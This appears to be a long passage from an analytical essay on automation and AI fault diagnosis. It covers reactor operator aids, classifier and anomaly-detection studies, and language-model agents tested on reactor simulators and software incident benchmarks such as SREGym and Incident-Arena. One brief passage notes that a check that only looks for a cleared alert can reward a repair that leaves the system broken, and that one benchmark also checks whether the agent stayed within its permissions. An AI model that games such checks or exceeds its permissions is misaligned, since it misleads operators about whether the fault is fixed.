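Average scores can hide brittleness. Suppose an aid raises correct diagnoses of familiar faults from 62 to 89 percent, like the help facility, but lowers them from 40 to 20 percent for faults outside its knowledge (the second pair of figures is invented). If one fault in 50 is unfamiliar, the overall share of correct diagnoses still rises:

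without the aid: 0.98 × 62 + 0.02 × 40 = 61.6 percent
with the aid: 0.98 × 89 + 0.02 × 20 = 87.6 percent

An experiment that drew its faults at random would show a large improvement and might not include any unfamiliar ones. The plant would probably have fewer accidents overall, but the aid would have halved the crew's chances of handling unfamiliar faults, the kind that Perrow thought caused normal accidents.

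### The ironies of automation

If the AI operator does more than advise, people have to take over when it cannot cope. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators. Those operators have to monitor the automation and handle the situations its designers could not, which are likely to be the hardest.

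Automation also takes away the practice that this job requires, because operators learn how a plant responds by controlling it and lose the skill if they seldom do. Even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. If the designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person watching it is poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice at taking over.

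Operators also need time to take over. Bainbridge mentions that they might arrive at a control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If an AI hands back control in the middle of an emergency, the crew has had no such preparation, and the time they need to catch up reduces the slack.

Bainbridge based her argument on what psychologists knew about industrial operators, and later experiments support much of it. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked automation by how much of the work it took over, from gathering information, through interpreting it, to choosing and carrying out an action. When the automation worked properly, people performed better and had a lower workload the more it did. When it failed,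 people who had relied on more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well.

The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing what they should do. Designers of AI operators may therefore get much of the benefit with less of the risk from a program that only explains the state of a plant. But explanations and instructions are hard to separate in practice. A trained crew that reads the diagnosis "the relief valve is stuck open" knows to close the block valve almost as clearly as if the program had instructed them to.

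The finding also concerns people who were still in charge of the task. It does not show that a highly automated system is worse overall. If automation fails rarely enough, its benefit in ordinary operation can outweigh the harm from its failures, as in the calculation above. This also depends on how severe the failures are, and in a nuclear plant they may be very severe.

### Idaho's operator support system

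Idaho National Laboratory later built a more capable aid, the Computerized Operator Support System. Its diagnostic program, PROAID, from Argonne National Laboratory, detects faults using a diagram of the plant's pipes and equipment and data from normal operation. When it finds one, the display highlights the suspect equipment and suggests a procedure.

*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of a computerized support system on a full-scale simulator with licensed operators from one US plant. Two crews of three took part in August 2016 and another crew of three a year later. The first two crews dealt with a failed temperature controller in the system that manages the reactor's water chemistry, once with the plant's existing analog board, once with modern digital displays and once with the support system.

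When the controller failed, its signal rose steadily with the analog board, but with the support system it rose, jumped about and then fell. The crews also met the same basic fault three times. Both factors would make a comparison of response times hard to interpret, but Ulrich and colleagues did not attempt one because they considered the sample too small for performance measures. They relied on what the operators said. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017), which covers the first two crews, likewise lists its results as matters of style, insights into operation and points for designers.

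The third crew saw PROAID working live. It took 18 seconds to detect a small leak in a pipe carrying water away from the reactor. The plant's ordinary alarms would not have sounded for 26 minutes. PROAID could not locate the fault exactly or determine whether it was a break or a blockage, because the pipe had too few sensors. In a second test, a seal on a reactor coolant pump leaked too little to trigger any plant alarm. PROAID traced the problem to the seal within seconds, and the operators confirmed it from the pressure readings within two minutes.

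Much earlier detection is the clearest benefit in any of the crew experiments. In the time budget, it adds more than 25 minutes of slack for a slow leak. It also leaves the crew useful work, because they have to find out what PROAID cannot determine. Ulrich and colleagues say that plants may have to install more sensors to get the full benefit.

The operators liked the system but worried about tunnel vision. A highlighted component could draw their attention to the wrong place, and a crew member following a procedure on a screen might stop watching the rest of the plant. They wanted to see how the program reached its conclusions, and they did not want computerized procedures to act on the plant without their permission. These are the opinions of nine people at one company, and a person who expects to resist tunnel vision may still suffer from it. But the worry about tunnel vision fits the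 narrower searches at Halden.

A simpler version for the turbine controls replaced a sensor reading it classed as faulty with its own estimate and displayed a message explaining the change. This would help if the sensor had failed. But if the sensor was right and the plant was behaving strangely, the crew would see a normal value in place of the evidence of trouble, which could mislead them much as the valve lamp misled the crew at Three Mile Island. Showing both numbers would be safer.

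Ulrich and colleagues also consider faults that the designer had not accounted for. They propose including general fault categories, so that the program could report that something was wrong, and perhaps where, without claiming to know why. They did not try this in the turbine tests. They had chosen four faults in advance and had not yet built a detailed model to detect them.

### What a scripted fault cannot show

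Each of these simulator tests followed a script of what would go wrong, and even crews that had not seen the script knew that they were in a simulator and that trouble was coming. Crews on a quiet night shift have no such warning, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that an AI operator would make them less ready for trouble.

Scripted tests also cover very few emergencies. The 38 cases that Roth and colleagues analysed are a lot for this kind of research, but they come from four versions of two emergencies. Suppose a crew with an AI aid handled all four versions correctly. If p is its chance of failing in an emergency of this general kind, the chance of four successes in a row is

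(1 − p)⁴

A crew that would fail in half of such emergencies still has a 6 percent chance of succeeding in all four, so four successes cannot rule out that failure rate at the usual 5 percent level. Testing more crews on the same four versions would show how much crews vary, but not how much emergencies do. The calculation also assumes that the next emergency resembles the ones in the test.

Researchers could simulate a novel combination of failures more closely by removing some faults from an aid's knowledge and then presenting those faults to the crew. They could also have the aid confidently give a wrong diagnosis and record how long the crew took to notice. These tests would measure brittleness directly and show whether people treat a language model differently from the rule-based programs used in most of these experiments. Questioning a language model about its reasoning might help operators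 catch a mistake, or its fluent answers might make them more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

But the researchers would still choose the faults, and the simulator could reproduce only behavior that its programmers understood. Carter's commission found that, before the accident, the Three Mile Island operators' training simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. An experiment on that simulator in 1978, with any crew and any aid, would have left out the combination of readings that most misled the operators.

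## Tests of data-driven diagnosis on faults it has not seen

Most diagnostic programs that researchers build today learn from examples of faults instead of following rules that experts wrote. They are much easier to test on unfamiliar faults than a crew is, because a researcher can leave a fault out of the training examples, present it to the program afterwards and repeat this thousands of times. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this or something similar. Their results depend heavily on what was unfamiliar and on whether the program had to detect the fault or name it.

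### How a program learns to recognize faults

The standard test case is the Tennessee Eastman process, Downs and Vogel's 1993 computer model of a real chemical plant. It has five main units, including a reactor and a condenser, and eight chemicals. In *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026), Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues used a version that records 53 quantities, such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates, every three minutes.

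They trained classifiers, programs that assign each set of readings to one category from a fixed list. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers run the simulated plant many times. In each run they introduce one fault, such as a sticking valve or the loss of a feed, and label the data with its name.
2. They rescale each reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a pressure in the thousands does not drown out a small flow.
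3. They feed the program stretches of data and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels.
4. They use some of the data that they held back to choose settings, such as the size of a neural network.
5. They run the finished program on fresh data. Its accuracy is the share of samples that it labels correctly.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested three classifiers on 20 faults. Two that combine many decision trees reached 91 and 93 percent, and a neural network that processes each stretch of data forwards and backwards in time reached 99 percent. Nuclear engineers also use classifiers, and *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes a project that trained nine types to identify the state of a simulated nuclear plant.

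### What a high score leaves out

The 99 percent answers the question "Which of these 20 faults is it?" in a test where it is always one of the 20. Given a 21st fault, an ordinary classifier still has to choose from its list, and its confidence may give no hint that anything is amiss. It computes a score s for each known fault and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(fault k) = exp(s_k) ÷ (sum of exp(s) over all known faults)

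Suppose there are three known faults, and a familiar case scores 4, 1 and 0 for them. The formula gives the first fault a probability of 94 percent. Now suppose an unfamiliar fault looks little like any of the three and scores 1, −2 and −3. The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, so it again gives the first fault a probability of 94 percent, even though the evidence for every known fault is weaker.

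A known fault can be hard to recognize under new operating conditions. The Tennessee Eastman plant can run in six modes, which differ in how much of each product it makes. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) includes a test in which a classifier trained on other modes had to identify 28 faults in a new one. With no adjustment for the new mode, it averaged 79 percent, ranging from 67 percent in the hardest mode to 89 percent in the easiest.

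A test can also overstate how well a program diagnoses faults if it reuses machine parts from the training data. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, studied programs that use vibrations to diagnose faults in bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly. Researchers usually have recordings from only a few bearings, and often put recordings of the same bearing in both the training data and the test. The program can then learn to recognize the bearing instead of the fault. On data from Paderborn University, a neural network scored 99 to 100 percent when the test included other recordings of bearings from the training data, on a scale where guessing scores 50 percent and perfect detection 100. With new bearings it scored between 54 and 77 percent, depending on how the researchers had processed the signal.

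They also checked 18 papers from 2025, which reported results from 94 to 100 percent. Seventeen had divided their data in ways that allow this kind of memorizing, and the other did not explain how it had divided its data. A near-perfect score may therefore not show that a program can recognize a known fault in a replacement part, let alone a fault that was not in its training data.

Combinations of faults are another difficulty, and the cause-consequence trees could not handle them either. If 1,000 components can each fail in one way, there are 499,500 possible pairs of failures and 166,167,000 triples. A typical dataset has around 20 single faults and often no combinations, although 20 faults alone can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

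Each pair also comes in many versions. If either fault can happen first and each can have any of ten sizes, 499,500 pairs become about 100 million cases. Running more simulations helps only if they differ in the right ways. The dataset in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) contains 11,000 simulated 72-hour reactor accidents, all of which begin with the same total loss of component cooling water. The dataset suits the paper's purpose of predicting how this accident develops, but a program trained on it would have no examples of accidents that start differently.

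### Watching for anything unusual

Anomaly detection does not need a list of known faults. Researchers train a program only on data from normal operation, and it learns to predict or reconstruct the plant's readings. It raises an alarm when the real readings differ too much from its own. Every fault in the test is therefore new to the program.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested five such detectors on 17 faults. They set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations above the average error in normal operation. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the detectors on four of the faults.

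| Fault | Fixed limits for each reading | Neural network that follows readings over time | Each reading predicted from all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water temperature, sudden change | 87 | 99 | 99.7 |
| Condenser cooling water temperature, sudden change | 41 | 29 | 99.7 |
| Temperature of one feed, random variation | 49 | 21 | 66 |
| Fault 19, whose nature the benchmark does not disclose | 42 | 23 | 69 |

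Predicting each reading from the others worked best overall. In the paper's summary, that method's detection rate is between 80 and 100 percent, but in the detailed results it is between 65 and 70 percent for five of the 17 faults. The results also omit faults 3, 9 and 15. *Explainability* (2021) left out the same three, which hardly change the noisy readings, because several earlier studies had found them unobservable or difficult to diagnose. Leaving them out is reasonable when comparing algorithms, but a plant's operators still have to deal with faults that its sensors barely register.

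Anomaly detectors also raise false alarms, and because real faults are rare, even a tiny error rate produces many of them. Suppose a program checks a plant once a minute, wrongly raises an alarm in 0.01 percent of checks, and never misses the one real fault that happens each year:

checks per year = 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600
false alarms per year = 525,600 × 0.0001 ≈ 53

The crew gets about 53 false alarms for each true one, so about 2 percent of alarms are real. For a novel combination that happens once in 20 years, the crew would get about 1,050 false alarms for each true one.

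Researchers often set much looser limits than this. Ammar Khodja and colleagues say their threshold corresponds to 99.73 percent confidence. If the other 0.27 percent of normal checks raised alarms, a system checking once a minute would raise about four false alarms a day. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026), which reports good results on some of the hardest Tennessee Eastman faults, sets its limit at a 1 percent false alarm rate, or about 14 a day.

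A stricter limit would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the weak faults. Operators could instead wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.01 percent would produce two in a row only about once in 190 years. The gain would be much smaller in a real plant, where a drifting sensor is still wrong a minute later. Waiting also uses up some of the slack that early detection was meant to create.

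### Allowing the answer "none of these"

An anomaly detector cannot identify which fault has occurred, even if it is a common one. An open-set classifier is meant to identify known faults and flag cases that match none of them.

*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) uses two rules that show how this works. The program represents each known fault by a central point and measures how far a new case lies from these points. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest known fault, d₂ the distance to the next nearest, and σ the normal spread of cases around the nearest one. The program answers "unknown" if

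d₁ ÷ d₂ > 0.3 or d₁ > 3σ

If σ = 1, a case at distances 1 and 8 is close to one known fault and far from the rest, so the program names that fault. A case at distances 4 and 5 breaks both rules, and the program answers "unknown". If two known faults happen together and are equally strong, the case may lie midway between them, say at 2.5 from each, and the first rule rejects it. If one fault affects the readings much more than the other, the case may lie at distances 1 and 7, and the program names the stronger fault and gives no sign of the weaker one.

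*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) reports the most impressive scores for this kind of method. Li and colleagues trained a program on normal operation and 12 faults of the Tennessee Eastman process, then tested it on those and on one fault they had left out of training. They ran 18 tests, one for each combination of three left-out faults and six pairs of operating modes.

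On average, each of six established methods mistook more than half of the unknown samples for something known. The new program made this mistake with 1.28 percent of them, and it wrongly rejected 1.12 percent of the known samples. The older methods struggled because the same fault looks different in different operating modes. A single region large enough to cover every version of a fault also covers a lot of empty space, where an unknown fault may fall. The new program instead draws a separate small region for each mode.

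This is good evidence that a program can detect that a fault is unfamiliar. However, the test held back only three faults, each occurring alone, from a benchmark whose faults researchers have studied for decades. The results also varied greatly by fault. All the older methods scored above 90 percent in overall accuracy on the loss of a feed, but some scored below 55 percent on the other two. Li and colleagues also ran the program on a small real heating and cooling rig, where it scored 99.7 percent, but the only faults were a blocked pump and a blocked pipe.

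False alarms are a problem here too. If the program checked a plant once a minute and rejected 1.12 percent of normal readings, it would report an unknown fault about 5,900 times a year.

### Learning single faults and recognizing pairs

Compound-fault models are meant to identify combinations of faults. Researchers train a separate yes-or-no detector for each fault, rather than one classifier that picks a single fault. Two detectors can then give a positive result at once, even if the training data never contained both faults together.

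Rico, Raghavan and Jayavelu (2025), in *Compound Fault Diagnosis for Train Transmission Systems Using Deep Learning*, trained 17 detectors on vibration and current readings from a train's motor, gearbox and two axle boxes. Together, the detectors can give 2¹⁷ = 131,072 different answers. The training data left out 20 of the dataset's 42 system states, all of them combinations of faults. The detectors were right 97.67 percent of the time on a test with single faults and 93.93 percent of the time on a larger test that included the combinations.

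Accuracy fell by less than four points, but it was measured by counting each detector's answer separately, which can make the diagnosis look better than it is. Only one to four faults are present at a time, so most detectors should answer no. Judging by the number of faulty samples in the larger test, a program that always answered "no fault" would have been right about 90 percent of the time. If the 17 detectors made errors independently, the chance that all of them were right about a given sample would be 0.9393¹⁷, or about 34 percent. Errors probably cluster in the hard samples, so the true figure may be higher, but it is likely to be far below 94 percent.

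Vieira and colleagues recommend the same design for bearings, and conclude that it can diagnose simultaneous faults even if the training data contains none. Sarker and Imtiaz (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning diagnosis of degradation mechanisms in lead-free RbSn0.5Ge0.5I3 solar cells*, ran a much stricter test on a simpler system. They simulated solar cells with one or two of six defects, such as high electrical resistance or flaws in the light-absorbing material. Their program had to infer the defects from how the cell's voltage changed with temperature and light.

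Six defects make 15 pairs. For each pair, Sarker and Imtiaz split the cells that had both defects into two halves and tested two versions of the program on the same half. The first version had also trained on the other half. The second had trained on each defect in other cells, but on no cells with both. The first version identified both defects, and no others, in 54.1 percent of the test cells, compared with 1.6 percent for the second.

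The program usually found one defect and missed the other. In all 15 pairs, the defect it found was the one that changes the readings more when it occurs alone. Sarker and Imtiaz think the readings contain too little information about the weaker defect. That can only be part of the explanation, because the version trained on the pair found both defects in more than half of the same cells. The readings often contained enough information, but the program needed examples of the two defects together.

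They conclude that a diagnostic program must train on simulations of every pair it has to recognize. Their training data had 27 to 47 cells for each pair. At 30 simulations each, the 499,500 pairs from 1,000 components would need about 15 million simulations, and the triples about 5 billion.

### Checking readings against physics

A program can also look for violations of physical laws, which hold for faults that nobody has thought of. Engineers call the mismatch between what a model of the plant predicts and what the sensors show a residual. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes the ideal version, a signal that is zero when nothing is wrong and not zero when there is a fault. A simple residual is a water balance:

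residual = metered flow in − metered flow out − rate at which stored water increases

If 1,000 gallons a minute flow into a tank, 200 flow out and the stored water rises by 800, the residual (inflow minus outflow minus the rise in stored water) is zero. If the tank also leaks 300 gallons a minute, the stored water rises by only 500 and the residual is 300. A leak shows up in the residual wherever it is and whether or not anyone has seen one like it. But two faults can cancel out. If the inflow meter also reads 300 too low, the residual is 700 − 200 − 500 = 0, and the leak is hidden.

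At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level kept rising even though the crew had cut back the water going in and was draining some off. A water balance that treated this level as a measure of the water in the reactor, and allowed for water expanding as it heats up, would probably have shown the amount of water increasing with no source. Since that is impossible, the result would have been reason to question the level reading or the assumption that it measured the water in the reactor. The balance alone could not have shown that boiling was the cause.

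Identifying a fault takes several residuals. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) explains that engineers design each residual to respond to some faults and not others, and record the pattern in a table called a fault signature matrix. For example, a leak might upset only the water balance and a blocked heat exchanger only the heat balance, while a faulty flow meter upsets both because both calculations use its reading. A leak and a blockage together would also upset both, so the program would detect that something was wrong but could not tell this new combination from a faulty meter without a third residual.

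Where researchers have no good equations, they are also learning residuals from data. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) describes a program that estimates how strongly each valve or motor affects the plant and looks for changes in those effects. Engineers don't have to model every component, but a learned relationship may not hold outside the conditions in the training data.

Most tests of residuals use faults their designers had in mind. *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (2026), for example, compares several types of residual on a simulated machine with moving joints and three kinds of fault. Two types had similar average accuracy, but one was better at recognizing a motor that had lost some force and the other at recognizing friction.

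The solar cell study allows a rough comparison of learned patterns and knowledge of physics on unfamiliar combinations of defects. Sarker and Imtiaz also tested conventional physics rules, whose thresholds they had set from healthy cells. The rules identified both defects in 22 percent of cells that had two, without having trained on any pairs. The learned program scored 1.6 percent on pairs it had not trained on. It scored 69 percent on the cells used to test the rules, but it had trained on every pair in them. The 22 and 1.6 percent figures come from different sets of cells, and 22 percent is still poor, but they suggest that knowledge of physics holds up better than learned patterns when the combination is new.

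### Are new accidents made of familiar parts?

A defender of data-driven diagnosis could reply that few accidents consist entirely of new failures. Perrow himself says that three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before. A program that has learned the individual failures might be able to diagnose new combinations of them, in which case the number of possible combinations would matter much less.

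The train and solar cell studies tested this, because every combination in them consisted of faults the programs had been trained on. The reply seems to hold best where each fault shows up in a different place. On the train, most components had their own sensors, and Rico and colleagues gave each detector only the readings relevant to its component. The detectors did worse on gearbox faults, which Rico and colleagues attribute to vibrations reaching the gearbox from the three other components connected to it. Perrow would call this interactive complexity.

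Tests on rotating machinery show a similar limit. In *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026), a program diagnosed faults under operating conditions missing from its training data. It scored above 80 percent in most experiments, against 20 percent for guessing, and did especially well when the new condition lay between familiar ones. It failed on features that appear only at high speed, because it had trained at lower speeds. Programs like these seem able to handle conditions between those they trained on, but not to anticipate behavior that arises only outside that range or when faults affect one another.

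Three Mile Island supports the reply more than it first appears to. The rising pressurizer level and falling pressure had occurred together at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier, when a similar valve stuck open. A program trained on recordings from that incident might well have recognized the leak. It would not have needed to recognize the full combination of faults, since closing the block valve would have stopped the leak whatever else was wrong. But if it behaved like the solar cell program, it would have reported whichever fault affected the readings most, and in the first minutes that could have been the loss of feedwater. The training set would also have had to include the Davis-Besse data, and warnings about that incident had not even reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

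The reply fails for the explosion at Moerdijk. The reaction between the catalyst and the ethylbenzene was unfamiliar because everyone believed it could not happen.

### Noticing, naming and acting

The evidence is strongest for detecting that something is wrong. Detectors trained only on normal data caught most of the Tennessee Eastman faults, and the best open-set program almost always recognized that a fault was not on its list of known faults. These results come mainly from simulators, where data from normal operation are cleaner than in an old plant with leaking valves, so false alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in practice.

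There is only weak evidence that programs can identify an unfamiliar combination of faults. In *AOI* (2026), too, a language model trained to diagnose cloud computing systems detected 90.9 percent of problems of types it had not trained on but located only 18.2 percent of them.

An operator may also be able to choose a safe action without naming the fault, as reactor crews do with symptom-based procedures. The classifier studies cannot show whether a program could do this, because they score labels and not actions. Accuracy can make a program look safer or less safe than it is. Confusing two leaks that both call for more water does no harm, but it lowers accuracy as much as confusing a leak with an overfilled reactor, which could lead to an action that melts the core. Vieira and colleagues similarly object that accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed fault as equally bad, although a missed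 fault is usually much worse.

The safe action must also cause little disruption when the alarm is false. At 53 false alarms a year, a crew that spent ten minutes checking each one would lose about nine hours, which a plant can easily spare. A program that shut the plant down every time would stop it about once a week, and its owner would soon disconnect it. At today's false-alarm rates, a detector of unfamiliar faults is therefore much better suited to prompting people to take another reading, or to starting a harmless, reversible action, than to taking drastic action by itself.

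## Tests of language-model agents as operators and diagnosticians

A language-model agent can investigate an unfamiliar fault, whereas a program that only reports the fault leaves the diagnosis to someone else. The agent consists of a large language model (a program trained on an enormous amount of text) and tools the model can use, such as a search of the plant's records or a command that opens a valve. Researchers have tested a few such agents on simulated reactors and many more on computer systems, where they can cause a fault on purpose and check the agent's diagnosis.

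### How an agent investigates a fault

Most of these agents work in a loop:

1. The agent receives a description of the trouble, such as an alarm or a complaint that a website is slow, and a list of the tools it may use.
2. It asks for some evidence, for example a graph of the last hour's readings, a page of a manual, or part of a log, the running record of events in a machine or program.
3. It writes down possible explanations and works out which reading would distinguish between them.
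4. It asks for that reading and revises its explanations. Steps 2 to 4 may repeat dozens of times.
5. It reports a diagnosis. Depending on its permissions, it then recommends an action or takes one, and checks whether the system has recovered.

At Three Mile Island, an agent would have started with falling pressure and a rising water level in the pressurizer. It might have listed a faulty gauge, an overfilled reactor and a leak near the top of the pressurizer as possible explanations. It could have tested for a faulty gauge by reading a second one, and for a leak by checking the temperature of the pipe below the relief valve and the water level in the sump.

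A classifier takes the same readings every time and picks a diagnosis from a fixed list, whereas an agent chooses which readings to take next and can name a cause that is on no list. A language model can also draw on general knowledge. Without any labelled examples of a boiling reactor, it can use the fact that water boils if its pressure falls far enough, and it might work out from this that the pressurizer gauge could mislead. In principle, diagnosing a novel combination of failures requires this kind of reasoning.

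*EviRCA* (2026) describes an agent that can look anywhere in the raw data. One part of the program plans the investigation, and another writes and runs code to search the data. This takes many steps and a lot of computing for each case, and the results are unstable. *EviRCA* instead uses conventional software to pick out the unusual readings and leaves only the final reasoning to the language model. This needs less computing, but the model receives only what the software's designers thought worth picking out, so it shares some of the classifier's weakness with unfamiliar faults.

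Long investigations also give errors more chances to build up. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose cloud computing failures, reports that making a model work step by step compounds its mistakes if the model is too weak for the task. If each step had a 1 percent chance of an uncorrected error, a 68-step investigation would avoid such errors only about half the time (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.50).

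### A reactor operator's exam

Until 2021, people who wanted to operate a US reactor had to score at least 80 percent on the NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examination, which had 50 multiple-choice questions on physics, heat and plant components. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave a language model all 14 exams held each March from 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main reactor types. They excluded three deleted questions, leaving 697.

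The researchers chose Gemma 4 31B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download, because nuclear companies often cannot send plant documents to an outside service. They tested it as released and after fine-tuning (further training on a particular subject) on 3,577 other exam questions, each with a worked explanation written by a stronger model. In some tests, software also searched Department of Energy handbooks and gave the model the most relevant passages.

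| Version of the model | Questions right (percent) | Papers passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9 | 0 |
| As released, with handbook passages | 62.3 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, with handbook passages | 79.8 | 8 |

The best version performs about as well as a borderline candidate. Larger commercial models might do better, but a power company might not be able to run them on its own computers.

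On the 2015 exam for boiling water reactors, the untuned model scored 48 percent, close to its average for that reactor type. The best version scored 68 percent, more than 11 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues infer that the training questions covered the exam's topics poorly, and warn that a deployed assistant would show no sign of such a gap. They did not measure the model's confidence, so the warning is plausible but untested.

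The exam is very different from running a plant in trouble. It has no questions on emergency procedures or on any particular plant, which the NRC tests separately. Each question contains all the necessary facts and offers the right answer as one of four options. A model that picks the right option for a bad reason gets full marks. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed too, but they lacked an explanation that fitted their particular set of readings.

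### Agents on simulated reactors

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, connected a language model to a reactor simulator. The agent could carry out commands and adjust the plant's settings. In one experiment, it had to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which operators dissolve in the reactor's water to absorb neutrons. It had relevant documents and a separate program that made predictions. In the other experiment, it wrote a new procedure modelled on one in the manual, with no further training. Both tasks are part of an operator's job, but two experiments cannot show how often an agent would succeed, and the boron problem was a single fault that the documents helped to explain.

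*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to advise on moving a test rig from idle to generating power. The model recommended raising the power in steps of 5 percent and holding each for 30 seconds. When the situation was ambiguous, it asked for more information instead of guessing. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault should do the same, but the test scenario was an ordinary start-up.

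The largest set of reactor results comes from a model that does no diagnosis. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a very small language model to change a simulated reactor's power by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons. The model receives the current and desired power and outputs a position, a time and a speed for each of two groups of rods. The simulator then carries out the command and returns the final power.

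After training on 1,000 examples, the model came within 5 percent of the target in 36.9 percent of 2,000 test runs. This rose to 83.9 percent with 10,000 examples and 97.4 percent with 100,000, when no run missed by more than 10 percent. A simple formula with six settings for different sizes of power change came within 5 percent in 75.8 percent of runs, though Lee and colleagues say that better conventional controllers exist and that they have not yet compared their model with them.

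These figures are impressive, but the task was narrow. The rods started in the same positions every time, nothing was broken, and the model gave one command without seeing how the reactor responded. Lee and colleagues say the work does not cover abnormal operation or faulty sensors. The results are evidence that a language model can learn to control a healthy reactor, but they are not evidence that it can diagnose a damaged one.

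### Why software is a better testing ground

Large websites and banking systems consist of dozens or hundreds of small programs, called services, that communicate over a network. A fault in one service can cause a delay in a seemingly unrelated one, much as trouble in Perrow's chemical plant could appear far from its source. Researchers can copy such a system, break it in a known way and test an agent on it many times. They can also study real failures, because companies keep detailed records of how their computers behave.

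*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examines OpenRCA, a set of 335 cases that Xu and colleagues released in 2025. An agent gets recorded data from a bank, a telecom company or an online market. It must name one or two root causes that began within a 30-minute period, giving the component, the reason and the starting time of each. Because the data are recorded, the agent cannot try a repair.

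AIOpsLab and ITBench, also from 2025, added running systems that an agent could repair. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SREGym* that these tests were too easy because most of their problems put one fault into an otherwise quiet system. SREGym has 90 problems, with faults in hardware, operating systems and services. It adds harmless disturbances that the agent must ignore, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has only 20 problems but checks the repairs more strictly.

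| Benchmark | Cases | What the agent works on | What counts as a successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 | Recorded data | No repair possible |
| AIOpsLab | 48 | Running demonstration services | Every service is up |
| ITBench | 42 | Running services | The alert has cleared |
| SREGym | 90 | Running services with background disturbances | The fault is gone and the system is healthy |
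| Incident-Arena | 20 | Running copies of real business software and a chat system | The system works under continued traffic, the repair lasts, and the agent has stayed within its permissions |

The last column matters because a test that checks only whether an alert has cleared can reward an action that leaves the system broken. The crew made a similar mistake when they relied on the lamp to tell whether the relief valve was closed.

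Clark and colleagues tested agents that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, among other models. Depending on the agent, 38.1 to 72.6 percent of the diagnoses were right and 40.4 to 78.5 percent of the repairs worked. In *Incident-Arena* (October 2026), Fu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and agent software, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu. The best combination passed in 64.3 percent of trials. The two studies used different problems and checks, so the lower figure in *Incident-Arena* does not mean that agents got worse.

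The agent with the best repair score in *SREGym* fixed more problems than any agent diagnosed correctly, so it must have fixed at least about 6 percent of them without a correct diagnosis. Symptom-based reactor procedures also rely on the possibility of fixing a problem without diagnosing it correctly. Such repairs are valuable, but a software agent can often restart a service with little disruption, whereas a reactor operator cannot fix an overheated core by restarting it.

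### When several things go wrong together

*SREGym* comes closest to testing for normal accidents because some of its problems combine faults. One of them starts with two bad settings. Each service waits only 50 thousandths of a second for a reply before giving up, and it may then try again up to 30 times. The system is also handling 3,000 requests a second. This works until the processors slow down for a moment. Replies then arrive too late, every service tries again at the same time, and the repeated requests keep the system too busy to reply. If each request led to all 30 further tries, the load would be 31 times as great:

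3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts a second

The processors soon recover, but the system stays jammed, which engineers call a metastable failure. It has both of Perrow's ingredients: several conditions that are harmless alone, and no slack once they combine. No part is broken, and the original trigger is gone by the time the agent starts, so the agent has to reason about how the settings, the load and a past disturbance interacted.

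In another problem, one fault stops a monitoring service from starting, and a second gives the wrong network address to the service that identifies users. Only the second affects customers. A good operator would fix that one first and still report both.

Clark and colleagues report that agents handled ordinary faults in the services well but did much worse on faults in other layers or with more complicated patterns. Overall results differed by up to 40 percent between kinds of failure. When several faults were present, agents tended to draw partial conclusions. The solar cell program that found one defect and missed the other had the same weakness, although it had learned from examples while these agents could investigate freely.

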